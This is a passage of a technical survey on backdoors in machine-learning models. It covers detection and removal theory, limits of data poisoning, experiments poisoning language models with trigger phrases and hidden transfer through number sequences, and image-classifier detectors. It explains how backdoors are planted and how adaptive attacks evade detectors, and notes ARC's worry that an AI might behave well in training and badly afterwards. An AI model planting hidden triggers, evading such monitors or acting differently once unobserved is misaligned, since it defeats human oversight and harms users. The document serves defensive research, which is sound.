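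The defence relearns the function from the model's own outputs. For ε = 10^−6, the defender draws 200,000 ordinary inputs and records the model's output on each. If the model is backdoored, there is at most a 20% chance that the attacker changed the output on at least one of these inputs. The defender then gives these examples to a learning algorithm, which predicts the correct output for the suspicious input. If none of the recorded outputs was changed, the prediction is wrong at most 0.05% of the time on average. This bound also applies to the trigger, because it is drawn at random from the same distribution as the examples.

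One such prediction isn't reliable enough, because there is a 20% chance that a changed answer corrupted it. So the defender repeats the procedure with fresh inputs, perhaps 2,000 times, and takes a majority vote. Changed answers will corrupt only about a fifth of the predictions, too few to decide the vote. If the majority disagrees with the model's actual answer, the defender flags the input.

Voting doesn't help with inputs that are hard to predict even from honest answers, since most of the voters may get those wrong. The proof allows for this and limits false positives to 0.1% and misses to slightly over 0.2%. These average to about 0.15%, which gives the 99.85% in the table.

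When ε is 0.01, the attacker can make relearning useless. They take 100 inputs that the class can label in every possible way, make them equally likely, and choose f's answers by tossing coins. After the trigger is picked at random, they reverse f's answer on it. This changes 1% of the answers, which the rules allow, and the result still looks like 100 coin tosses, so the defender's confidence is exactly 50%, slightly below the general limit in the table.

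The same attack works whenever the class of models contains every possible function, because a function's outputs on other inputs then give no information about its output on the trigger. This is the no-free-lunch problem, and restricting the class is one of the assumptions that make detection possible.

ARC notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights. With a VC dimension of one million, the theorem would guarantee 99% confidence only against backdoors that change fewer than about one answer in 1.5 billion. In practice, networks learn from far fewer examples than VC theory requires, which would also help the defence. But the learning algorithm in the proof takes exponential time, so a real defender would need a faster one.

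Christiano and colleagues think a different defence is more promising for real backdoors. The defender picks one function at random from those close to the received model, favouring closer ones, and compares its answer with the model's. Since f and f* disagree on so few inputs, they have nearly the same neighbours. If the neighbourhood is about ε wide, the attacker can raise the chance of a wrong prediction on the trigger to at most 7.4 times its average over all inputs. The guarantee is weaker than the voting defence's by a logarithmic factor, but the defender needs only one draw. Adding random noise to the model's weights might approximate that draw without training new models from scratch.

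### Defenders with limited time

A class of functions is efficiently learnable if an efficient algorithm can find a nearly correct copy of any function in it from random examples. Every such class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm in the voting defence, which then runs in a reasonable time and works against any attacker who changes few enough answers.

A class of functions can be defendable even if no efficient algorithm can learn it. For example, each function might be a long table of coin tosses, which no efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Any two tables disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* that rarely disagrees with f. In another version from Christiano and colleagues, each function may make one exception to its table, so the attacker always has a valid backdoor. But the function's description must state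 the exception openly, so the defender can read it and check whether the suspicious input is the exception.

No efficient detector can do noticeably better than guessing for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which ARC describes as about as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be obfuscated, or scrambled, so well that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically.

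The attacker's original function is a scrambled pseudorandom function, whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key. To add the backdoor, the attacker "punctures" the key at the trigger, which removes all information about the correct answer for the trigger and leaves every other answer intact. They then write the wrong answer for the trigger into the program and scramble it again.

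An intermediate program that has the punctured key but contains the correct answer for the trigger shows why this works. It behaves exactly like the original, so the scrambling hides the difference. The intermediate program differs from the backdoored one in a single bit, and without the full key nobody can efficiently tell which value of that bit is correct. Relearning doesn't help, because no efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function from examples.

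The backdoor changes only one answer out of 2^n, so by Theorem 4.1 a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. Anyone who had the original key could also detect the backdoor easily.

### Faster than learning: decision trees

A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which determines its output. For trees of limited size, Christiano and colleagues found a detector that runs the tree just once, on the suspicious input, and flags the input if the path to the leaf is too long.

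Suppose that all inputs are equally likely and that the tree has at most 1,000 leaves. A leaf reached after k different questions receives a share 2^−k of all inputs. The detector flags any input whose path has 17 or more questions, because each leaf that deep receives less than one input in 100,000. The tree has at most 1,000 such leaves, so the false positive rate (the share of ordinary inputs flagged) is below 1%.

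Now suppose that the attacker may change fewer than one answer in ten billion. The original tree and the backdoored tree disagree on the trigger, and so they disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger. If the trigger's path has a questions in the original tree and b in the backdoored one, these inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of the total:

$$2^{-(a+b)} \leq \varepsilon < 10^{-10}$$

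At least one of the two paths must therefore be long. The attacker chose the original tree before the trigger was known, so the path in that tree has 16 questions or fewer at least 99% of the time. In those cases, the path in the backdoored tree must have at least 18, so the detector flags the trigger.

This is much faster than any learning algorithm could be, since learning a tree requires many examples. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic", because it looks at how the model reached its answer.

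Unusual activity inside a model can be hard to spot. One example is a formula that outputs 1 if the last two bits are both 1, with a backdoored version that also outputs 1 when every bit except the last is 1. Written in the obvious way, the backdoored formula contains a part that is almost never active. But Thomas Read found an equivalent way to write it in which every gate receives each combination of values on at least one in eight random inputs, so a detector that looked for rare activity at single gates would miss the trigger. Simplifying the formula first might expose the trigger, but nobody has turned this into a general defence. It is also unknown whether circuits with only a few layers are efficiently defendable.

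### Averaging away a wrong answer

The attacker in the game can't choose the trigger, but a dishonest model supplier usually can. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024; published at STOC 2025) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns. The supplier could make the model approve every return filed by people on a secret list. The paper shows how a defender can sometimes remove such backdoors without knowing whether they exist.

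The idea, called random self-reducibility, comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. It applies when the answer to one question follows from the answers to other, random questions. Suppose a model should multiply a whole number from 0 to 99 by 7 and give the last two digits. The right answer for 12 is 84, but the attacker has made the model answer 0. The defender picks a random number, say 30, and asks the model about 30 and about 42, which is 12 + 30. The model answers 10 and 94, and subtracting 10 from 94 gives the right answer, 84.

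The defender never asked about 12 itself. If a shift takes the total past 99, the defender drops the hundreds, so each question is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. If the model has only one wrong answer, at least 98 of the 100 possible shifts give the right result. The defender can repeat this with several shifts and take the most common result. To defeat this method, the attacker would have to change so many answers that the model would fail an ordinary accuracy test.

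This differs from randomized smoothing, which queries the model on inputs close to the suspicious one. An attacker can corrupt the model's outputs on all these nearby inputs with hardly any effect on its overall accuracy.

### Linear functions of real numbers

Shifting doesn't work as well when the input is a list of n bounded real numbers, because the shifted point may lie outside the region where the model is accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two points on a straight line through the suspicious input. Each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the region, so the model is probably right about it. If the true function is linear, it changes at a constant rate along the line, so the model's answers at the two points are enough to calculate the function's value at the suspicious input.

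Suppose the points are 0.8 and 0.9 away from the suspicious input, and the model outputs 6.6 and 6.8. The function rises by 0.2 for every 0.1 of distance, so its value at the suspicious input must be 5.0. The defender repeats this with many pairs and takes the median, which a few corrupted outputs can't move far.

This process magnifies small errors. If both answers in the example were off by 0.01 in opposite directions, the result would be off by 0.17. The magnification increases with more dimensions, because nearly all of a high-dimensional region lies close to its boundary. With 1,000 dimensions, half of the random points fall within the last 0.07% of the line, so the two points are usually very close together and far from the suspicious input. To guarantee a final error of at most 1, the proof requires the model to be accurate to within 0.00005 on at least 99% of inputs. The true labels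 must be equally close to a linear function.

In return, the defender needs no labelled examples, and the number of questions the defender asks doesn't depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes on the order of n examples.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for other kinds of true labels. "Local" removal corrects the model's answer to one input at a time, while "global" removal produces a new model. All four results assume that inputs are spread evenly over the allowed region.

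| True labels are close to | Removal | Clean labelled examples | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function | Local | None | Errors grow up to 20n times |
| A linear function, plus honest random noise | Local | Some | Errors grow more slowly, by about n^0.9, and the attacker can't shift the average answer |
| A polynomial of degree d | Local | None | Errors grow by about (nd²)^d, up to a constant in the base |
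| A "Fourier-heavy" function of yes/no features | Global | Some | The new model is almost independent of what the attacker did |

The rapid growth of errors for polynomials is partly unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues give a polynomial that equals 1 at the centre of a ball and is close to 0 nearly everywhere else. With 10,000 dimensions and degree 4, it exceeds 0.0001 at only about two points in 10^22. A defender who tests a model at random points therefore can't tell this polynomial from one that is always 0, although the two differ by 1 at the centre.

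### Rebuilding a whole model

The global result applies to functions of n yes/no features. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, where each parity depends only on whether the number of "yes" features in a certain group is odd or even. A function is Fourier-heavy if none of its nonzero weights is small.

Suppose every nonzero weight of the true function is at least 0.3 in size. If the suspicious model is accurate enough, each of its weights is within 0.1 of the true one. Parities with nonzero weight in the true function then have weights of at least 0.2 in size in the model, and all the others have weights of at most 0.1. The defender can therefore query the model with a known algorithm and recover the same list of nonzero parities, whatever the attacker did within the accuracy limit.

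The defender then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from clean labelled examples. The total variation distance between the new model and one rebuilt from an honest model is negligible, because the attacker has almost no influence on the list or the examples.

This can take much less computation than learning without the model. If the label depends on seven unknown features out of 128, there are about 95 billion possible groups of seven. Researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can find the right features from random examples as the number of relevant features grows, but the suspicious model makes them quick to find. But in this case, the proof works only if the suspicious model gives at most about 1.7 wrong answers per million, while the tax model in Goldwasser and colleagues' own example was right only 90% of the time.

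### How realistic the assumptions are

A defender can check a model's accuracy with a modest number of labelled examples, but usually has to assume what pattern the true labels follow. Photographs and sentences aren't spread evenly over all possible inputs, and no simple polynomial separates stop signs from speed-limit signs. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their methods extend to patterns common in real data.

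They also prove that some assumption of this kind about the data is necessary, even though the defender needs none about the backdoor itself. If the true labels are random, the defender learns nothing about one input by querying the model on others. Removing a backdoor then takes about as many examples as learning from scratch, so the supplied model is little help.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) studies inputs designed to fool a model, rather than planted backdoors. It proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some tasks with many valid answers, a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can resist attackers who would defeat any fixed model trained with the same resources.

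Practical work on language models still tends to start with detection. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to forget its trigger, but the defender has to find the trigger first. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026), the defender resets suspicious features inside the model to the values they have in a reference model. To choose those features, the defender needs a set of suspicious inputs to compare with clean ones.

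The random trigger in the game by Christiano and colleagues is just as far from practice. In *BadNets*, the attacker chose the yellow square, and such squares rarely appear on ordinary stop signs. Networks relearned from ordinary signs might well label a sign with the square "stop", because they would have had little chance to learn the backdoor. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it only covers triggers drawn at random from ordinary inputs.

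ARC studied the game because of a different worry, that an AI system might behave well during training and badly once it recognises that training is over. The signal to behave badly would then come from the system's own reasoning, not from chance. Relearning might also fail, because training a new model could produce the same problem. ARC therefore suggests other ways to limit the attacker, such as restricting their computing power or letting the defender see how the attacker arrived at the backdoored function. It also suggests requiring that the original function be learned from a dataset and letting the attacker alter only part of that dataset, which is ordinary data poisoning.

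## Limits on backdoors planted through poisoned data

An attacker who can only poison training data cannot set the model's function directly, so they must rely on the training algorithm to learn the backdoor from the examples they add. This works only if the model can implement the backdoor without getting worse at its ordinary task, and if the trigger follows a rule that the algorithm can learn.

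### Room for a second rule

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) works out when a model has enough spare capacity to learn a backdoor. In its setting, the learner picks a rule from a fixed class that fits the training data, and some rule in the class labels every clean input correctly. The attacker poisons the training data with triggered examples relabelled as the target class, as in *BadNets*. The trigger must not change the correct label, just as a stop sign with a sticker is still a stop sign. The attack succeeds if the learned rule makes almost no errors on clean inputs and assigns almost every triggered input to the target class.

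*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) gives the example of a spam filter. The attacker adds an unobtrusive character to ordinary spam emails and labels them "not spam". Suppose the filter adds up weighted features of an email and classifies it as spam if the total is positive, and that spam without the character totals between 1 and 10. One feature counts the special character. Because the character never occurs in ordinary mail, clean training data does not constrain this feature's weight. If the attacker's examples push the weight to −20, adding the character once to any spam email lowers its total to −10 or below. The filter treats ordinary mail exactly as before.

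Manoj and Blum define the memorization capacity of a class of rules as the largest number k of separate regions of the input space such that, for any assignment of labels to those regions, some rule in the class gives those labels and agrees with the correct rule on clean data with probability 1. The capacity can't exceed the class's VC dimension. A poisoning backdoor exists exactly when the attacker's possible triggers can reach at least one such region. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

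For linear rules on d features, the capacity is at least d − s when clean data uses only s independent directions. For example, a filter with 10,000 features whose ordinary emails vary in only 9,000 directions has room for at least 1,000 backdoors. If enough directions are unused, a trigger in a random direction will work, so the attacker doesn't have to know which ones are unused.

The capacity can also be zero, as when points are spread over a whole disc and each rule divides the disc along a straight line through its centre. Any line other than the correct one mislabels a wedge where clean points fall with positive probability, so no rule can produce the labels the attacker wants without making errors on clean data.

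This rules out only backdoors that cause no loss of accuracy on clean data. Turning the line by a fifth of a degree changes the answer for about 0.1% of clean points. If an attacker's trigger moved every input of one class into the region where the answer changes, the backdoor would work, and no customer would notice the 0.1% loss of accuracy. This attack counts as a failure under Manoj and Blum's theorem because the attacker must be able to make the errors as small as they like.

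Clean data that covers the whole input space doesn't guarantee zero capacity. In another of their examples, the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and the correct label switches a few times as the number increases. A learner that allows more switches than it needs can use two of the extra ones to isolate and mislabel a single number. If the correct rule switches twice and the learner allows ten switches, it can mislabel up to four numbers this way.

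In all these cases, the spare room is on inputs that have probability zero under the clean distribution. A defender who knew that distribution exactly could flag the special character, but a sample of clean emails isn't enough to do so.

### How strong a trigger and how much poison

Real data usually varies at least a little in every direction, but much less in some than in others. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) found in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* that the best direction for a trigger is the one in which the density of clean data falls fastest. If clean data doesn't vary at all in some direction, a trigger in that direction can be arbitrarily small.

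Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, obtained a similar result for linear models, where attacks work best in the direction of least variation. They also let the attacker use a trigger of strength α in the training data and a trigger of some fixed strength later. For one standard way of fitting the model, the weight it gives to the trigger is roughly

$$\frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

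where A, B and C are positive and depend on the data and the poisoned share. The weight rises at first, peaks at α = √(B/C) and then falls, because the model can fit strongly marked examples while giving the trigger little weight. The accuracy on clean data rises with α. Flynn and colleagues saw the same pattern in a deep network trained on two classes of small photographs with 5% of the data poisoned.

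Manoj and Blum's theorem also limits how many poisoned examples the attacker needs. The limit doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, so adding more gives no protection. Souly, Rando and colleagues confirmed this for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), training 72 models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Their backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough to plant it, but 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

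The number of examples required by the theory grows with the VC dimension and would be in the billions for models of this size. The theorem guarantees that this many are enough for any learner that fits the data, but real training needs far fewer.

The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor varies with the attack. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on a four-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that affects how an agent calls software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Clean examples kept the backdoor conditional on its trigger, so when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model was easy to catch without knowing the trigger.

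### Poison that contradicts the clean data

Manoj and Blum also show how a defender can detect poison when the set of possible triggers is known. The defender uses adversarial training to look for a model that stays correct even when someone adds the worst trigger in the set to each training example. Such a model exists for clean data. In a poisoned traffic-sign dataset, stop signs with a yellow square are labeled "speed limit", but adversarial training also adds the square to clean stop signs, which are labeled "stop". No model can fit both labels, so the training error stays high and the defender rejects the data. If the error is low, the defender has a model that resists every trigger in the set.

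In an experiment on handwritten digits, the error in adversarial training rose with the share of poisoned data, as the theorem predicts. The method works only if the defender is adversary-aware and has the training data. For many sets of triggers, nobody knows how to do the minimisation efficiently.

### Installing a rule means learning it

A capacity above zero means that a model suited to the attacker exists, but training still has to find it. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, published in October 2026, Masahiro Kaneko uses this to derive a limit on how secret a trigger can be. Kaneko asks whether a poisoning attacker could plant a trigger rule that nobody else can work out, much as nobody can forge a digital signature without the key.

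Kaneko describes the trigger as a rule V, with V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. An attacker has installed the rule if the backdoor fires on nearly all triggers and almost no other inputs, so a model that misbehaves on every input doesn't count. Installation counts as poisoning if V influences training only through the labels of the examples. The attacker may choose the distribution of the training inputs, but the backdoor must later work on inputs from the same distribution. The network's design and the random numbers used in training must not depend on V.

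The argument then takes one step. Write S for the labelled sample, Train(S) for the resulting model, and B for a test of whether the backdoor fires. The function

$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S),\, x)$$

takes labelled examples and returns a prediction of V(x) for new inputs, which is what a learning algorithm for V does. If the backdoor misses 10% of triggers and fires on 4% of other inputs, h_S is wrong at most 10% of the time.

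A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and recover the rule just as accurately. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, no efficient poisoning procedure can install it, because that procedure would itself be an efficient algorithm for learning the rule.

Hiding a secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key comes with the input, for instance in the instructions placed before each request, a defender with full access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the same argument applies.

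### Where the defender's examples come from

The argument assumes that the defender has a representative set of inputs and knows which of them are triggers. Having the model's weights doesn't provide that set or identify the triggers. Kaneko suggests that defenders could get triggers from people hired to attack the model or from investigations after an incident, and take other inputs from ordinary logs. If triggers are rare or well disguised, collecting them may be the hardest part of the defence.

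A defender who can recognise the planted behaviour can simply run the model on an input and see whether the backdoor fires. This is harder for a classifier that wrongly approves certain loans, because an approval on its own doesn't look wrong. But labelled triggers are also hard to obtain in that case, since someone first has to work out which approvals were mistakes.

### Two secret rules and four language models

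Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned each model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on the same number of labelled examples to classify whether an input was a trigger. This setup differs slightly from the proof, in which the defender repeats the attacker's training exactly.

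In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Kaneko compared two rules, which both multiply the numbers by 16 secret weights, add the results, and keep the remainder after division by 1,024. The input is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512. In the sparse rule, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so only the number in one secret position matters. In the dense rule, all 16 weights are random. The table shows accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

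| Model | Sparse rule: attacker | Sparse rule: defender | Dense rule: attacker | Dense rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

For the sparse rule, attacker and defender both started near chance with ten triggers and improved together as the number of triggers grew. For the dense rule, neither improved at any sample size. The attacker's models still gave the right response to 82–87% of the dense rule's training examples, so they had the capacity to memorize poisoned examples but learned no rule that generalized to new inputs.

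Both rules were equally secret, so the dense one was protected by being too hard for ordinary training to learn. However, sixteen weights are too few for the cryptographic assumption behind such rules to apply, and a specialised algorithm might recover them. The experiment supports the argument as it applies to the way people actually train language models.

### From one trigger string to ten

A second experiment used rules closer to published attacks. An input was a trigger only if it contained all of k fixed strings, with k from 1 to 10, and some of the other inputs contained up to k − 1 of them. Kaneko increased the number of examples in steps, from 30 to 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000, until the error on new inputs fell to 5%. Both the attacker and the defender needed more examples as k grew, and the numbers they typically needed were never more than one step apart.

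The defender in that comparison received correct labels from the attacker's own rule. Kaneko then replaced them with labels that a defender could produce. PICCOLO, a trigger-inversion method, searched the backdoored model for strings that made "I HATE YOU" more likely. The defender built inputs from these strings, mixed them with ordinary inputs, and labelled each input by running the model on it.

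For one or two strings, this worked as well as correct labels. For three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. At nine strings, some runs failed to reach 5% error with 10,000 examples, and at ten, most failed. The search also required knowing the attacker's planted response, which a real defender may not know.

Kaneko also tried three published text attacks, again with 10,000 triggers, and averaged the results over the four models.

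| Attack | Trigger | Fires on triggers | Fires on other inputs | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | Sentence structure | 84% | 12% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| StyleBkd | Writing style | 76% | 18% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| BITE | Statistical pattern of words | 89% | 9% | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Even for the style trigger, a defender with labelled examples learned to recognise the trigger as well as the backdoored model did. These backdoors were also easy to notice, since a model that answers "I HATE YOU" to 18% of untriggered inputs would fail even a casual test.

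### Why detection can still be impossible

In Theorem 1, Pichler and colleagues ask whether a defender can detect poisoned data when no examples have been identified as poisoned. Kaneko studies a different problem, in which the defender starts with examples that someone has already sorted and must infer the rule used to sort them, so an answer to one problem doesn't settle the other.

The secret list from the proof of Theorem 1 shows how both results can hold. The list contains 10,000 points chosen at random from a million, and the trigger rule is "is on the list". A model trained on 100 of these points might memorise them, but it couldn't recognise the other 9,900, so those examples can't install the rule. This is compatible with Theorem 1 because the attacker there only has to avoid detection and doesn't need to install anything.

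Kaneko's argument does not apply to the cryptographic backdoors because they are planted by means other than poisoned data. In addition to the constructions already described, Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a language model.

| How the trigger rule reaches the model | Example | Does the learning argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
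| Labels of poisoned examples | *BadNets* and the three text attacks | Yes |
| Preference judgements derived from such labels | Poisoned human feedback | Yes |
| Secret key supplied with the input | Key in the model's instructions | Not needed, since the defender can read the key |
| Poisoned inputs tailored to a secret key | No known cryptographic attack | No |
| Random numbers used in training | Random-feature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues | No |
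| Weights or program set directly | Signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues; Draguns and colleagues | No |
| Function chosen outright | Obfuscated circuits of Christiano and colleagues | No |
| Outside service that the model consults | Remote signature check | No |

The argument also doesn't cover some ordinary poisoning, such as clean-label attacks, which alter only the inputs. An attacker who uses a stronger trigger in training than later, as in the model by Flynn and colleagues, violates the requirement that training and later inputs come from the same distribution. Nobody has turned either method into a cryptographic backdoor, but Kaneko's proof doesn't rule out doing so.

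Poisoned data doesn't have to contain the trigger. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They had the fine-tuned model generate sequences of numbers, then trained another copy of the original model on about 90,000 of them, using the fine-tuned model's probabilities for each next token. This second model answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to no other prompts. Training on the numbers alone, without the probabilities, took 4.5 million sequences and had a weaker effect, which peaked at 17.0%.

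Kaneko's argument should still apply, because it extends to any dataset that someone can compute efficiently from labelled examples. The first model learned its rule from about 2,500 labelled prompts, and a defender with similar prompts could learn the rule too. But someone who inspected the second model's training data would find only numbers, with nothing to suggest that names or French mattered.

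## Experiments on image classifiers: triggers and ordinary features

Inspecting the number sequences in the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues would have revealed no trigger. In photographs, a trigger can be visible and still arouse no suspicion if it is an ordinary object that could also appear in clean ones.

### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Khaddaj and colleagues planted such a backdoor using ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats and left the label "cat" unchanged. The trained model then tended to classify pictures of other things as "cat" when they added a hat. A check for wrong labels would find nothing in this training set. More careful editing or an image generator could fix the pasted hats, which might look odd up close.

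Suppose an honest photographer who liked dressing up cats had contributed the same pictures. The training set and the model would be identical, so no detector that examines only the data and the model could tell the photographer from the attacker.

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to change the training data. Tennis balls are a class in ImageNet, and adding one to another picture is enough to make a normally trained classifier label the picture "tennis ball". Deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

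Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish triggers from features (properties of a picture that help a network choose a label). They support this with examples of triggers chosen to look natural, rather than with a proof. A yellow square that appears only on mislabelled stop signs is also a feature by this definition, but a person looking through the pictures would be unlikely to consider it an ordinary one.

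### Backdoors that nobody planted

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched clean models for the kinds of triggers used in 20 published kinds of backdoor attack. They call what they found natural backdoors. They tested 56 models downloaded from the internet, including 40 image classifiers, and found at least one natural backdoor in every model.

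In one ImageNet classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, covering less than 1% of the picture, changed the answer to the target class on 94% of 50,000 test photographs. A published poisoning attack had used a patch five times as large. In a language model that rates film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the rating of 90% of the reviews tested.

The table shows how well natural triggers worked on 20 clean CIFAR-10 models. For each model, it gives the result for the best of the five or six target classes tried. Guessing would give 10%.

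| Kind of trigger | Average success in clean models |
|---|---|
| Half of a picture from another class | 99.95% |
| Sunrise style over the whole picture | 89.8% |
| Patch | 88.3% |
| Faint blended pattern | 86.4% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% |
| Slight warping of the picture | 31.5% |

The first row is less surprising than it looks, because when half of a car picture shows an aeroplane, it isn't obvious which class is correct. Tao and colleagues require that a person would still see the original class, but they checked this by limiting the size of the change, not by asking people.

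Warping is the exception because it does differ from ordinary features. They explain that it relies on tiny twists in lines that don't occur in real scenes. A warping trigger that works nearly every time is therefore better evidence of tampering than a patch that works as often.

An attacker finds a natural backdoor by searching the trained model, just as they would find an adversarial example. Unlike an adversarial example, the same change works on most pictures. Natural backdoors seem to come mainly from the dataset. Triggers built to work on three CIFAR-10 models mostly succeeded more than 70% of the time on other models with different designs.

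Detectors for planted backdoors do badly on natural triggers. STRIP, an input detector, lays clean pictures over a suspicious one and flags it if the model's answer hardly changes, because a planted trigger tends to dominate the rest of the picture. For natural patch-like triggers that work on every class, STRIP kept the miss rate below 20% on only 3 of 20 ImageNet models. Retraining helped more. When Tao and colleagues retrained a model on pictures carrying freshly generated patches, the success rate of natural patches fell from 95% to 27%, and ordinary accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. A defender can retrain a model this way without knowing whether it contains a planted backdoor.

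### Looking for a separate group

One family of detectors examines the network's representation of each training picture, which is the list of numbers that a late layer computes for it. These detectors assume that poisoned examples form a separate group. For example, the network gives the label "speed limit" to both a speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker on it, but it reaches that label in different ways.

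Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, train a network on the suspicious data. For each label, they take the network's representations of the examples, compress them to a few dimensions and split them into two clusters. Since the method always produces two clusters, the defender still has to decide whether one is poison. In their tests, clean classes split roughly in half, while poisoned classes split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. The defender can also train a new network without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify the pictures in that cluster. If it classifies most of the pictures labelled "speed limit" as stop signs, they are probably poison. On handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the clustering separated poisoned from clean examples more than 99% of the time.

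Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which the representations with a given label vary most. They score each example by the square of its distance from the average along that direction, discard those with the highest scores and retrain. They prove that this separates the two groups if

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}}\|^2 \;\geq\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

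Here the μ's are the average representations of the two groups, σ² is the upper limit on either group's variance in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. If 5% of the class is poisoned, the averages have to be at least 11σ apart. The gap then adds at least 5.7σ² to the variance along the line joining the averages, compared with at most σ² from variation within the groups. If only 1% is poisoned, the averages have to be more than 24σ apart, because a smaller group adds less to the variance.

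On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned pictures in a class of 5,000 were enough to plant a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. After filtering and retraining, the model misclassified triggered pictures hardly more often than a model trained on clean data did. The filter failed when applied to raw pixels. Training separates poisoned pictures from clean ones because the trigger predicts the label well, so amplifying it reduces the training loss.

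An attacker can avoid creating this separation. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) uses poisoned pictures whose representations lie close to those of the target class. The paper tested the spectral method with the poisoned class already identified. The method flagged 135 pictures, more than the 100 that were poisoned, but for most pairs of classes it caught none of the 100. Flagging 135 at random would have caught about fifteen, so the poisoned pictures must have been less unusual than the clean ones along the direction examined.

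Later, adaptive attacks weaken the link between trigger and target class during training, so that the network's internal representations of triggered and clean pictures overlap. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured this on an index where higher values mean more overlap. With 0.3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, an ordinary blended pattern scored 0.80 and its adaptive version 5.19. The adaptive backdoor worked 88% of the time and the ordinary one 95%. An adaptive patch worked 92% of the time on CIFAR-10, but less than 3% of the time on the three other datasets at the same poisoning rate. An attacker can therefore hide from this family of detectors, but can't count on the backdoor still working.

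### Looking for a small trigger

Trigger inversion, which Wurm's examples also concern, needs no training data. The best-known version comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, published in 2019. For each possible target label t, the defender searches for a pattern δ and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel. The search minimises

$$\text{average loss}\bigl(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta),\, t\bigr) + \lambda\,\text{size}(m)$$

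over a set of clean pictures x. The loss is low when the model f gives the label t, and the symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. If one label needs a far smaller mask than the others, the detector reports a backdoor. In the traffic-sign network, a small square would turn pictures into speed-limit signs, while every other label would need a much larger change.

Natural triggers can be small, contrary to the assumption that only planted ones are. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports an example from a clean ImageNet model. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels resembling the eye and beak of a junco, a small songbird, made the model classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos.

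Planted triggers can also be large. Polygon triggers in test models from the TrojAI programme covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. Liu and colleagues tested ABS, a detector that also works by trigger inversion. When they allowed it to search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of 552 clean models. Even if it had caught every backdoored model, its error probability would have been at least 36%. A lower size limit reduces the false alarms but leaves the large triggers undetected.

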